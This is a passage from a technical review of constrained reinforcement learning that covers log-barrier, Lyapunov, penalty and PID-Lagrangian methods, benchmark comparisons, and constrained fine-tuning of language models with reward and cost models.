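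To test how much of CPO's safety comes from its recovery step, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, compared CPO with a simple rule that maximises reward after a safe policy and minimises cost after an unsafe one. Averaged over 12 simulated robot tasks, 37 per cent of the policies during training broke the cost limit under CPO and 46 per cent under the simple rule. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery alone can explain CPO's performance. That goes a little too far. CPO's constrained step did help, since CPO had fewer unsafe policies than the simple rule on nine tasks and more on only one.

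### Log barriers

Log-barrier methods maximise

B(θ) = V_r(θ) + η log(b − V_c(θ)), with η > 0.

The logarithm tends to minus infinity as the slack b − V_c(θ) goes to zero, so a policy that climbs B in small enough steps stays inside the limit. The gradient is

∇B = ∇V_r − η/(b − V_c) · ∇V_c.

This is the gradient of the Lagrangian with λ = η/(b − V_c). For η = 0.01, λ is 0.1 when the slack b − V_c is 0.1, 1 when the slack is 0.01, and 10 when it is 0.001. The push away from the boundary therefore grows as the policy approaches it, and there is no separate multiplier to update.

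The price is a final policy that stops short of the limit. In the go-or-stop problem with limit 0.5, B is p + η log(0.5 − p), and its maximum is at p = 0.5 − η. More generally, suppose a policy θ maximises the Lagrangian for its own λ = η/(b − V_c). Since the dual function never falls below V_r⋆,

V_r⋆ ≤ V_r(θ) + λ (b − V_c(θ)) = V_r(θ) + η.

The optimality gap is therefore at most η, or mη with m constraints. If θ is only a stationary point of B, it satisfies the KKT conditions except that λ times the slack equals η instead of zero.

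A barrier can work even where there is a duality gap. In the tied process with reward p², cost p and limit 0.5, the barrier objective B with η = 0.01 has a local maximum at p ≈ 0.49, close to the solution p = 0.5, whereas the Lagrangian at λ = 1 has a minimum at that solution. The starting point still matters, because gradient ascent on B from any p below about 0.01 ends at the worst policy, p = 0.

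### Step sizes that preserve feasibility

A large step can jump over the barrier. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this with a step size that adapts to the slack. If ∇V_c has Lipschitz constant M, moving a distance x in a direction where the cost has slope h raises the cost by at most hx + Mx²/2. Restricting the distance to

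x ≤ slack / (2|h| + √(M · slack))

ensures that a step uses up at most half of the slack. With h = 1 and M = 10, the permitted distance is 0.033 at a slack of 0.1 and 0.0005 at a slack of 0.001. A second cap on the step size ensures that B also improves.

The agent has only estimates of the slack and the slope, so it uses a lower confidence bound for the slack and an upper confidence bound for the slope. If these bounds fail with probability q for each constraint and update, all T policies satisfy all m constraints with probability at least 1 − mTq. For one constraint, 10,000 updates and a total risk of 1 per cent, q must be one in a million. Such a small q is practical because the width of the confidence bounds grows only like √(log(1/q)).

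Halving the slack at every update would still bring progress to a stop. To rule this out, Usmanova and colleagues assume an extended Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition: from every policy close to the boundary, some direction changes all nearly binding costs at a rate of at least l. The slack then stays above cη with high probability, where

c = ½ · ( l / (4L(2m+1)) )^m

and L bounds the gradients of the reward and costs. For l/L = 0.1, c is about 0.004 with one constraint but 3 × 10^-14 with five. Usmanova and colleagues consider the condition automatically satisfied when there is only one constraint. However, it still requires ∇V_c to have length at least l near the boundary, and the earlier example V_c(θ) = b + θ³ violates it.

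The method's main drawback is the number of trajectories it needs. An error of σ in the estimated slack changes the coefficient of ∇V_c by about ησ/slack². When the slack is of order η, σ must be of order η² to keep the resulting gradient error below η, which takes about η^-4 trajectories per update. In the two-state process, a policy with cost 0.19 has a slack of 0.01. Estimating its cost to within slack², or 0.0001, would take about 15 million episodes per update.

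### Two convergence theorems for log barriers

Usmanova and colleagues prove convergence to an approximate KKT point. Each update raises B by at least order η³ until the gradient of B is smaller than about η, so about η^-3 updates are enough. Their definition of an approximate KKT point requires feasibility and bounds λ times the slack, so it excludes overly cautious policies with a large λ.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply the same algorithm to policy gradients and prove a global guarantee. As in the average-reward analysis, a small transfer error rules out poor stationary points of the Lagrangian. For one constraint, this gives

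V_r⋆ − V_r(θ) ≤ η + (1+λ)·√ε_bias/(1−γ) + (G/σ_F)·‖∇B(θ)‖,

where λ = η/(b − V_c(θ)), G bounds the norm of ∇log π_θ, and σ_F is a lower bound on the nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix. (The printed version has a bound on the second derivative of log π_θ in place of G, but the argument needs the first derivative.) Since a small gradient now implies a small loss of reward, the number of updates falls to about η^-2.

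| | Usmanova and colleagues | Ni and Kamgarpour |
|---|---|---|
| Returned policy | ε-approximate KKT point | Reward within order ε + √ε_bias of V_r⋆ |
| Updates | ε^-3 | ε^-2 |
| Samples per update | ε^-4 | ε^-4 |
| Total samples | ε^-7 | ε^-6 |
| Conditions on the policy class | Smooth values with known constants | Bounded derivatives of log π_θ, relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy, small transfer error |

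Both theorems also need a known, strictly feasible starting policy and the extended Mangasarian-Fromovitz condition. The result of Ni and Kamgarpour is unusually complete because it shows that every policy is feasible and that the last one is globally near-optimal, without needing a simulator that can restart from any state. But its constants are enormous. With one constraint, the number of samples includes a factor of (1−γ)^-22, which is 10^22 at γ = 0.9. The final bound multiplies the transfer error by (1−γ)^-3, so at γ = 0.9 an ε_bias of 0.0001 can allow a reward loss of 10, the largest possible value, before other constants are included.

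Relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy allows the Fisher matrix to have zero eigenvalues, so redundant weights alone don't violate it. Softmax policies still violate it as they become deterministic. Ni and Kamgarpour suggest restricting the parameters to a compact set, but their algorithm does not enforce this, and the restriction is not always enough for a network. If a policy's logit is v·tanh(wx), where x describes the state, the derivative with respect to w is proportional to v. As v goes to zero, one nonzero eigenvalue generally shrinks like v², so the nonzero eigenvalues have no positive lower bound that holds for all weights.

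Usmanova and colleagues also tried their barrier method on a policy with about 588,400 weights that steered simulated robots using camera images. They first trained it to reach a large goal area, then made the goal smaller. The barrier method kept the cost within the limit after the change for all three robots. An augmented Lagrangian method had to relearn its multiplier and exceeded the limit, though it ended with slightly more reward. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because the cost estimates came from a learned model and were biased.

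### Tightening the limit

A simpler precaution is to train with the limit b − κ instead of b. If a primal-dual method guarantees an average violation of at most κ, its average cost is then within the original limit. Slater's condition bounds the loss of reward. Give the occupancy measure of an optimal policy the weight 1 − κ/ξ, and that of a policy with margin ξ the weight κ/ξ. The mixture costs at most b − κ, and its reward is at most

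κ / ((1−γ) ξ)

below the optimum. At γ = 0.99 with a margin of 10, tightening by 0.1 costs at most 1 unit of reward. The amount κ must be smaller than ξ, and the tighter problem has a smaller margin and so possibly a larger multiplier.

Ni and Kamgarpour list a 2023 natural-gradient method, C-NPG-PDA, that achieves zero average violation with about ε^-4 samples for Fisher non-degenerate policies. Their own method needs about ε^-2 times as many because it keeps every policy safe, not just the average. In the earlier example, training alternates between policies with costs b + 1 and b − 1. Tightening the limit by κ = 0.1 lowers these to b + 0.9 and b − 1.1 if the swings stay the same size, so every second policy is still unsafe. Making every policy safe would require a κ of at least 1. For CPO, κ would have to be as large as the worst-case violation, which usually exceeds the available margin.

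### Lyapunov constraints

CPO's error arises because the new policy visits different states. A Lyapunov constraint avoids this problem by limiting the cost advantage in every state. Sikchi and colleagues build on a 2018 method by Chow and colleagues, which requires

E[ A_c(s, a) ] ≤ (1−γ)(b − V_c(π)) for every state s,

where the action a comes from the new policy. The right side spreads the remaining slack evenly over time. By the performance difference lemma, the new policy's cost exceeds V_c(π) by at most the largest of these expected advantages divided by 1−γ, which is at most b − V_c(π). The new policy is therefore feasible however far it is from the old one. The name comes from an equivalent proof that constructs a Lyapunov function, an upper bound on future cost that remains valid from each state to the next.

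This budget can be very restrictive. At γ = 0.99, a policy with cost 24 and a limit of 25 may add only 0.01 in each state. When the cost equals the limit, the budget is zero and training can get stuck. Suppose each episode is a single decision in state A or B, with equal probability. "Go" costs 1 in both states but earns 3 in A and 1 in B, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that goes only in B earns 0.5 on average, while the best policy goes only in A and earns 1.5. Switching to the best policy would raise the cost in A, which the constraint forbids even though the cost in B would fall by the same amount. CPO's surrogate allows this exchange because it averages over states.

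Sikchi and colleagues replace each state's constraint with a log barrier with coefficient β, then follow the gradient at the current policy within a trust region. At that point the old and new policies coincide, so the barrier's coefficient is the same in every state. The direction of ascent is therefore that of

∇V_r − β/((1−γ)(b − V_c)) · ∇V_c,

which is the ordinary log-barrier gradient with η = β/(1−γ). Their usual β of 0.005 corresponds to η = 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The size of the step depends on the trust region and not on the slack, so neither the Lyapunov proof nor the theorems for log barriers guarantee feasibility. In practice the method was still much safer than CPO on the 12 robot tasks, with about 4 per cent of policies unsafe during training. On the worst task the share was 34 per cent, and there even training on cost alone had not produced a safe policy.

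### Penalties inside a trust region

Recent hybrids try to remove the need for a feasible start. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduce FCPO, which moves CPO's surrogate constraint into the objective:

maximise C^r_π(π') − σ · max(0, C_π(π') − b) subject to D̄ ≤ δ.

C^r_π is the surrogate for reward. The penalised problem permits every policy in the trust region, so it needs no separate recovery step. The penalty is exact, meaning that if CPO's problem has a solution and σ is at least its optimal multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solution. A quadratic penalty with a finite coefficient generally leaves some constraint violation.

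Sun and colleagues prove their main theorem for an ideal update with divergence penalties. For a large enough σ, a feasible policy stays feasible while its reward improves, and an infeasible policy's violation never increases. That violation need not reach zero, because the policy may be at an infeasible stationary point. The printed divergence terms also lack a factor of 1/(1−γ) required by the underlying bound of Achiam and colleagues, so at γ = 0.99 they are 100 times too small. For the trust-region version, the bound on worst-case violation is CPO's bound plus any remaining surrogate violation, so it is no tighter than CPO's.

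The implemented algorithm is further from the theorem. It splits the problem into simpler steps with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) and updates the network with a clipped loss like that of PPO. For one constraint, its two auxiliary updates combine into

λ ← min( σ, max(0, λ + ρ (C_π(π') − b)) ),

where ρ is a step size. FCPO is thus close to a primal-dual method that updates λ several times on each batch of data and caps it at σ. This may explain why changing σ from 5 to 40 made little difference in the experiments, as the cap has no effect if λ stays below 5. The trained policies had a mean cost below the limit on six of eight tasks.

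### What safe training requires

A method that guarantees feasibility from the first update must start from a safe policy. Usmanova and colleagues obtained theirs by training on an easier task, and Sikchi and colleagues by training on cost alone. Either procedure can involve unsafe policies, so for a physical system it would have to be run in a simulator or start from a cautious hand-written controller. FCPO doesn't need a safe initial policy, but its early policies can exceed the limit.

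The log-barrier guarantees also require a known smoothness constant. Ni and Kamgarpour use M = (G² + G')/(1−γ)², where G' bounds the second derivative of log π_θ. If G and G' are both 1 and γ = 0.99, M is 20,000. Even with a slack of 1 and a cost gradient of zero, the weights can then move by only about 0.007 per update. The true constant is usually unknown for a deep network, and an estimate that is too low invalidates the guarantee, while one that is too high slows training further.

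The number of samples is the remaining obstacle. Finding an approximate stationary point of a smooth nonconvex function from noisy gradients takes at least order ε^-4 samples in the worst case, even without constraints. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the difference between this and the ε^-7 bound for their algorithm to safety. At ε = 0.1, the two bounds are 10,000 and 10 million samples, ignoring constants. But the ε^-7 figure is an upper bound for one safe algorithm, while the ε^-4 figure is a lower bound for unconstrained problems, so a better safe algorithm might need fewer samples. Ni and Kamgarpour likewise leave open whether safe exploration itself requires so many samples near the boundary, or whether the requirement comes from their algorithm and its analysis.

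## Experiments with deep policies and language models

Experiments with deep policies can test some predictions of the convergence theorems even when the theorems' conditions are hard to check. Predictions about cost are the easiest to test, because evaluators can measure a policy's cost directly but rarely know the best achievable reward.

### Six walking robots

Ding and colleagues tested the sample-based version of NPG-PD on six simulated robots: an ant, a humanoid, a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker, a hopper and a swimmer. Each robot learned to move with its average speed limited to 25. They compared NPG-PD with four other algorithms. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag each add a learned multiplier to a standard policy-optimisation algorithm. FOCOPS is a trust-region method that needs only first derivatives, and CUP improves the policy and then projects it towards the feasible set.

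On the ant and the humanoid, NPG-PD earned more reward than all four competitors at a similar cost. On the walker it did about as well as PPO-Lag. On the hopper, oscillation early in training slowed it down, but it still finished with more reward than CUP and FOCOPS.

The runs show that the method can train policies on tasks far larger than a gridworld. They give little information about the theorem, because Ding and colleagues report learning curves but no estimates of the transfer error or the Fisher eigenvalues. TRPO-Lag also takes natural-gradient steps, so the natural gradient alone cannot explain why the method outperforms it. Each task was also run with only three random seeds.

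### Final costs in independent benchmarks

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared eight algorithms on eight robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a six-legged robot has to walk without letting certain feet touch the ground. Every algorithm trained for 500 million steps with ten seeds. The final policy counted as safe if its mean undiscounted cost over 128 episodes was below 25. The table shows how many of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty each algorithm was safe on, and how many it had the highest reward on among the safe algorithms.

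| Algorithm | Treatment of the constraint | Safe | Safe with highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | Multiplier with gradient updates | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 20 | 6 |
| PPO-PID | Multiplier with PID updates | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Switching between reward and cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPO-Cost | Cost subtracted from the reward | 12 | 1 |
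| PPO-Sauté | Remaining budget added to the state | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | None | 3 | 2 |

PPO-Cost was safe on seven of the eight easiest tasks but on only two of the hardest, which supports the objection that a hand-chosen weight has no simple relation to the resulting cost. PPO, which ignores the constraint, was safe on three tasks, so those tasks cannot show how well the other algorithms enforce a limit.

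CRPO's count fell from six tasks at the lowest level to three at the highest. This is consistent with its theorem, which concerns a randomly chosen candidate and allows a tolerance above the limit, whereas the benchmark measured the last policy against the exact limit. A method that hovers around the limit of 25 can fail such a test by a tiny margin, and the count does not distinguish that failure from a large one.

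Reward rankings are less reliable than the safety counts. On a box-pushing task, lowering PPO's clipping parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three algorithms from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. The parameter limits how far each update moves the policy and has nothing to do with the constraint. The number of seeds also affects reliability. The 95 per cent confidence interval extended on average about 40 per cent either side of the mean with three seeds, and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

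PPO-Lag's good safety record does not hold in every study. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag stayed above the limit in its tests, and that PCPO, a variant of CPO, also exceeded it. The paper proposes a competing method, but its results are still a reason not to rank these methods on a single benchmark.

### What a well-chosen multiplier achieves

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) came close to testing how near a good fixed multiplier would bring the policy to the cost limit if training could maximise the Lagrangian exactly. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and selected the best one for each cost limit. They compared it with multipliers adjusted during training by gradient ascent or a PID controller. Each task had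 two limits, giving 16 settings with ten seeds each. The costs below are means and standard deviations across seeds over the last 5 per cent of training.

| Task and limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| Hopper, 400 | 429 ± 199 | 358 ± 35 | 347 ± 45 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |
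| Settings with mean cost within the limit | 9 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 9 of 16 |

The fixed multiplier on HalfCheetah is the most informative case. The mean cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428, which is close to the largest possible for that mean because costs on this task range from 0 to about 1,000. Seven seeds near zero and three near 950 would produce roughly these figures. All ten runs had the same multiplier, so they probably found two very different kinds of policy with similar Lagrangian values, much like p = 0 and p = 1 in the tied two-state process. A mean cost within the limit therefore does not guarantee that the network chosen for deployment will meet the limit.

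Gradient ascent usually brought the mean cost close to the limit, but this is weak evidence of good optimisation. Each update raises λ by at least η(V_c(θ_k) − b), so adding up T updates gives

(1/T) Σ_k (V_c(θ_k) − b) ≤ (λ_T − λ_0) / (ηT).

If η = 0.01 and λ rises by 2 over 1,000 updates, the average violation is at most 0.2, apart from errors in measuring the cost. The inequality requires only that λ does not keep growing, so it can hold without strong duality or a good policy. A low average cost therefore does not test the theorems' claims about reward.

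The sweep over fixed multipliers can also be used to check the oracle assumption of Paternain and colleagues. Exact maximisers of the Lagrangian lie where a straight line of slope λ touches the set of attainable costs and rewards from above, so they must trace a concave curve whatever the policy class. The measured curve for the hopper was not concave, because it was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. Spoor and colleagues smoothed the curves and measured undiscounted totals, either of which could have contributed. If neither explains the shape, training failed to maximise the Lagrangian for some multipliers.

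Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag with limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found a reward curve closer to the theory. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by more than loosening it to 35 increased it. A concave perturbation function predicts this, although results at three limits cannot rule out a duality gap elsewhere on the curve.

### Violations during training

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better in the comparison from Safety Gym, the 2019 predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. That result already cast doubt on the practical value of CPO's per-update bound.

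In tests by Sikchi and colleagues on 12 Safety Gym tasks, 37 per cent of CPO's policies were unsafe during training, against 54 per cent for PPO-Lag. Almost all of the difference comes from the four tasks with a four-legged robot, where CPO had no unsafe policies but its final reward was at most 1.4 per cent of unconstrained PPO's, so the robot had hardly learned to do anything. On the other eight tasks, the shares were 55 per cent for CPO and 53 per cent for PPO-Lag. These figures suggest that the approximations in the implemented version of CPO matter.

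Tomilin and colleagues averaged the positive part of the violation over all of training and divided it by the limit, so periods below the limit could not cancel out violations. Of the four algorithms they compared on the easiest level, P3O learned fastest but had the largest violations on all but one task. On a task that restricts a humanoid's speed, its average violation was larger than the limit itself, which was 25. PPO-Lag and PPO-PID also exceeded the limit on that task during training, but all three algorithms satisfied it at the end.

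None of these benchmarks tests the log-barrier theorems, which require a safe starting policy and known smoothness constants. All four algorithms noticeably violated the limit on two navigation tasks. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues observed oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments when they used ordinary Lagrangian training, and they treated this as a problem of control engineering. An ordinary multiplier update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. A PID controller adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost:

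λ_k = max(0, K_P·Δ_k + K_I·I_k + K_D·max(0, V_c(θ_k) − V_c(θ_{k−1}))).

Δ_k = V_c(θ_k) − b is the violation, and I_k = max(0, I_{k−1} + Δ_k) is its running sum, kept nonnegative. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is essentially the ordinary update with step size K_I.

The go-or-stop problem shows what the proportional term does. Let x = p − 0.5 be the distance from the solution, and treat training as continuous in time with a policy step size of one. Then

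x'' + K_P·x' + K_I·x = 0,

which is the equation of a spring with friction K_P. Without the proportional term there is no friction, and x oscillates for ever. In the tied two-state process the friction becomes K_P − 2, because the reward p² curves upwards. A proportional gain above 2 therefore makes p = 0.5 stable despite the duality gap. The augmented Lagrangian needs a penalty coefficient above the same threshold, and Stooke and colleagues note that the two methods have similar damping effects.

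Their experiments used networks with memory and a wide range of K_I values. With the integral term alone, a larger K_I made the swings in cost smaller and faster until they disappeared, but reward eventually fell. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), by contrast, lists excessive oscillation as the effect of a high multiplier learning rate. The spring equation can reconcile the two findings. Raising K_I a hundredfold shortens the period tenfold and makes the swings in λ ten times larger relative to those in cost. Noise in the measured cost then causes large swings in λ. In one run with a large K_I, λ kept jumping between extremes, and the agent could seldom focus on reward.

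An infinitely fast multiplier would behave even more abruptly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact minimiser of the Lagrangian over λ is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value when the cost is above it. This jump occurs even with perfect cost estimates. A quadratic term in λ removes it, but an entropy bonus does so only if the policy also adapts to each new multiplier.

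Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of adding a proportional gain in four environments, with four runs per setting. Gains of 0.25 and 1 both reduced violations for all integral gains K_I below 0.1. In a separate test, the derivative term prevented overshoot. These controllers can change the multiplier λ quickly, whereas the convergence proof of Tessler and colleagues assumes that λ changes more slowly than the policy. The experiments show that λ need not change slowly for good behaviour on these tasks, but they do not extend the proof to faster changes.

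Later results are mixed. In CRAX, PPO-PID violated the limit less than PPO-Lag during training on every easy task where either violated it. Spoor and colleagues found that their PID controller was often worse at the end of training, but they tested only one setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. With these gains, the proportional term adds only 0.002 to λ when the violation is 20. In the spring equation, the ratio of friction to the minimum that prevents oscillation is K_P/(2√K_I). This ratio is 0.005 for their setting and 5 for K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, a setting that Stooke and colleagues used successfully. The comparison with a toy problem is rough, but it suggests that the later test had almost no damping.

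*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the PID version had a lower mean cost than TRPO-Lag (13.7 against 16.7), but its worst episodes were worse, with a 99th-percentile cost of 83 against 64.

The starting value of λ also affects training. In the tests of *CSPO*, PPO-Lag became overly cautious when λ started high, and violated the limit for long periods or oscillated when it started low. Reward scale is part of the difficulty, because multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the optimal multiplier ten times larger without changing the best policy, so a user would have to retune every gain. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, after which training on one task looked nearly the same for rewards multiplied by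 0.1, 1 and 10. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that drive the cost, and includes PID and ordinary updates as special cases.

### Constraints for language models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a response. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates helpfulness from harm. A reward model r(x, y) scores how helpful response y is to prompt x, and a cost model c(x, y) scores how harmful it is. With a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model π_ref, the problem is to

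maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b.

If we treat a whole response as one action, expected reward and cost are linear in the response probabilities, and the divergence is convex. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this structure to obtain strong duality under a regularity condition and to reduce the search over all policies to a search for one multiplier. The problem is still nonconvex in the network's weights.

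Like an entropy bonus, the divergence penalty gives each multiplier a unique best policy,

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ).

Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives

D(λ) = λb + β · E_x log E_{y∼π_ref} [ exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ) ].

The slope of D is b minus the expected cost of π_λ, and its curvature is the average variance of the cost under π_λ divided by β. D depends only on the reference model and the two scoring models, so a developer can use one-shot dualisation, which means estimating the optimal multiplier from sampled responses before training and then training the model once with the reward r − λc.

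The method is sensitive to errors in λ when β is small. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a risky answer, with reward 1 and cost 1, or to refuse, with reward 0 and cost 0. For a cost limit of 0.1, the optimal λ is 1.22 if β = 0.1 and 3.2 if β = 1. If the estimate of λ is 0.1 too low, the expected cost rises to 0.23 for β = 0.1 but only to 0.11 for β = 1. The expectation over π_ref is also harder to estimate for small β, because a few rare responses with high scores can dominate it.

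A trained network will only approximate π_λ. If its penalised objective at λ is δ below the maximum, its average divergence from π_λ is exactly δ/β. For costs between −C and C, Pinsker's inequality then limits the error in expected cost to

C · √(2δ/β).

With C = 1, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the network's cost can differ from the intended cost by up to 0.14. This bound requires the divergence penalty, and it is useful only if training gets close to the global maximum.

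Other methods alternate between updating the model and the multiplier. According to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), versions that take only a few gradient steps on the model per multiplier update, including those used in Safe RLHF, lack last-iterate guarantees even when the problem over response probabilities is convex-concave. The paper proposes optimistic updates, which in their usual form add the latest change in the constraint violation to the violation itself. Over time, these changes sum to a proportional term, so an optimistic multiplier is a PI controller with K_P = K_I.

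*ConstrainedSQL* (2025) considers models that turn questions into database queries, with limits on several expected rewards. Its theorem assumes that a strictly feasible parameter vector exists and bounds the duality gap mainly in terms of the parameterisation gap ν, which measures how well the network class can represent arbitrary policies. If ν is zero, so is the duality gap. The bound resembles that of Paternain and colleagues for nearly universal classes. The theorem does not give the value of ν for any particular language model.

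### Meeting the cost limit and being safe

As with robots, a limit on average cost can allow rare failures. Suppose c is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, and the limit is 0.01. If one prompt in 200 asks for something dangerous, the model can comply every time with an expected cost of 0.005. The share of dangerous prompts may also rise after deployment, and the same model exceeds the limit if that share passes one in 100.

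*Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead constrains each training example separately during supervised fine-tuning. It proves strong duality for an augmented Lagrangian under mild conditions, even though the problem is nonconvex in the weights. The proof uses a relaxed problem in which every parameter vector is feasible, so a zero duality gap does not mean that each example meets its original limit.

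Optimisation can also magnify errors in the cost model. The duality result in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* assumes that the reward and cost models are fixed and bounded, but not that the cost model is correct. Suppose two harmful responses are equally helpful, and the reference model produces the first 10,000 times as often as the second. The cost model correctly gives the first a cost of 1 but mistakenly gives the second a cost of 0. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula for π_λ multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by e^10, or about 22,000. The second response is now about twice as likely as the first, but adds nothing to the measured cost.
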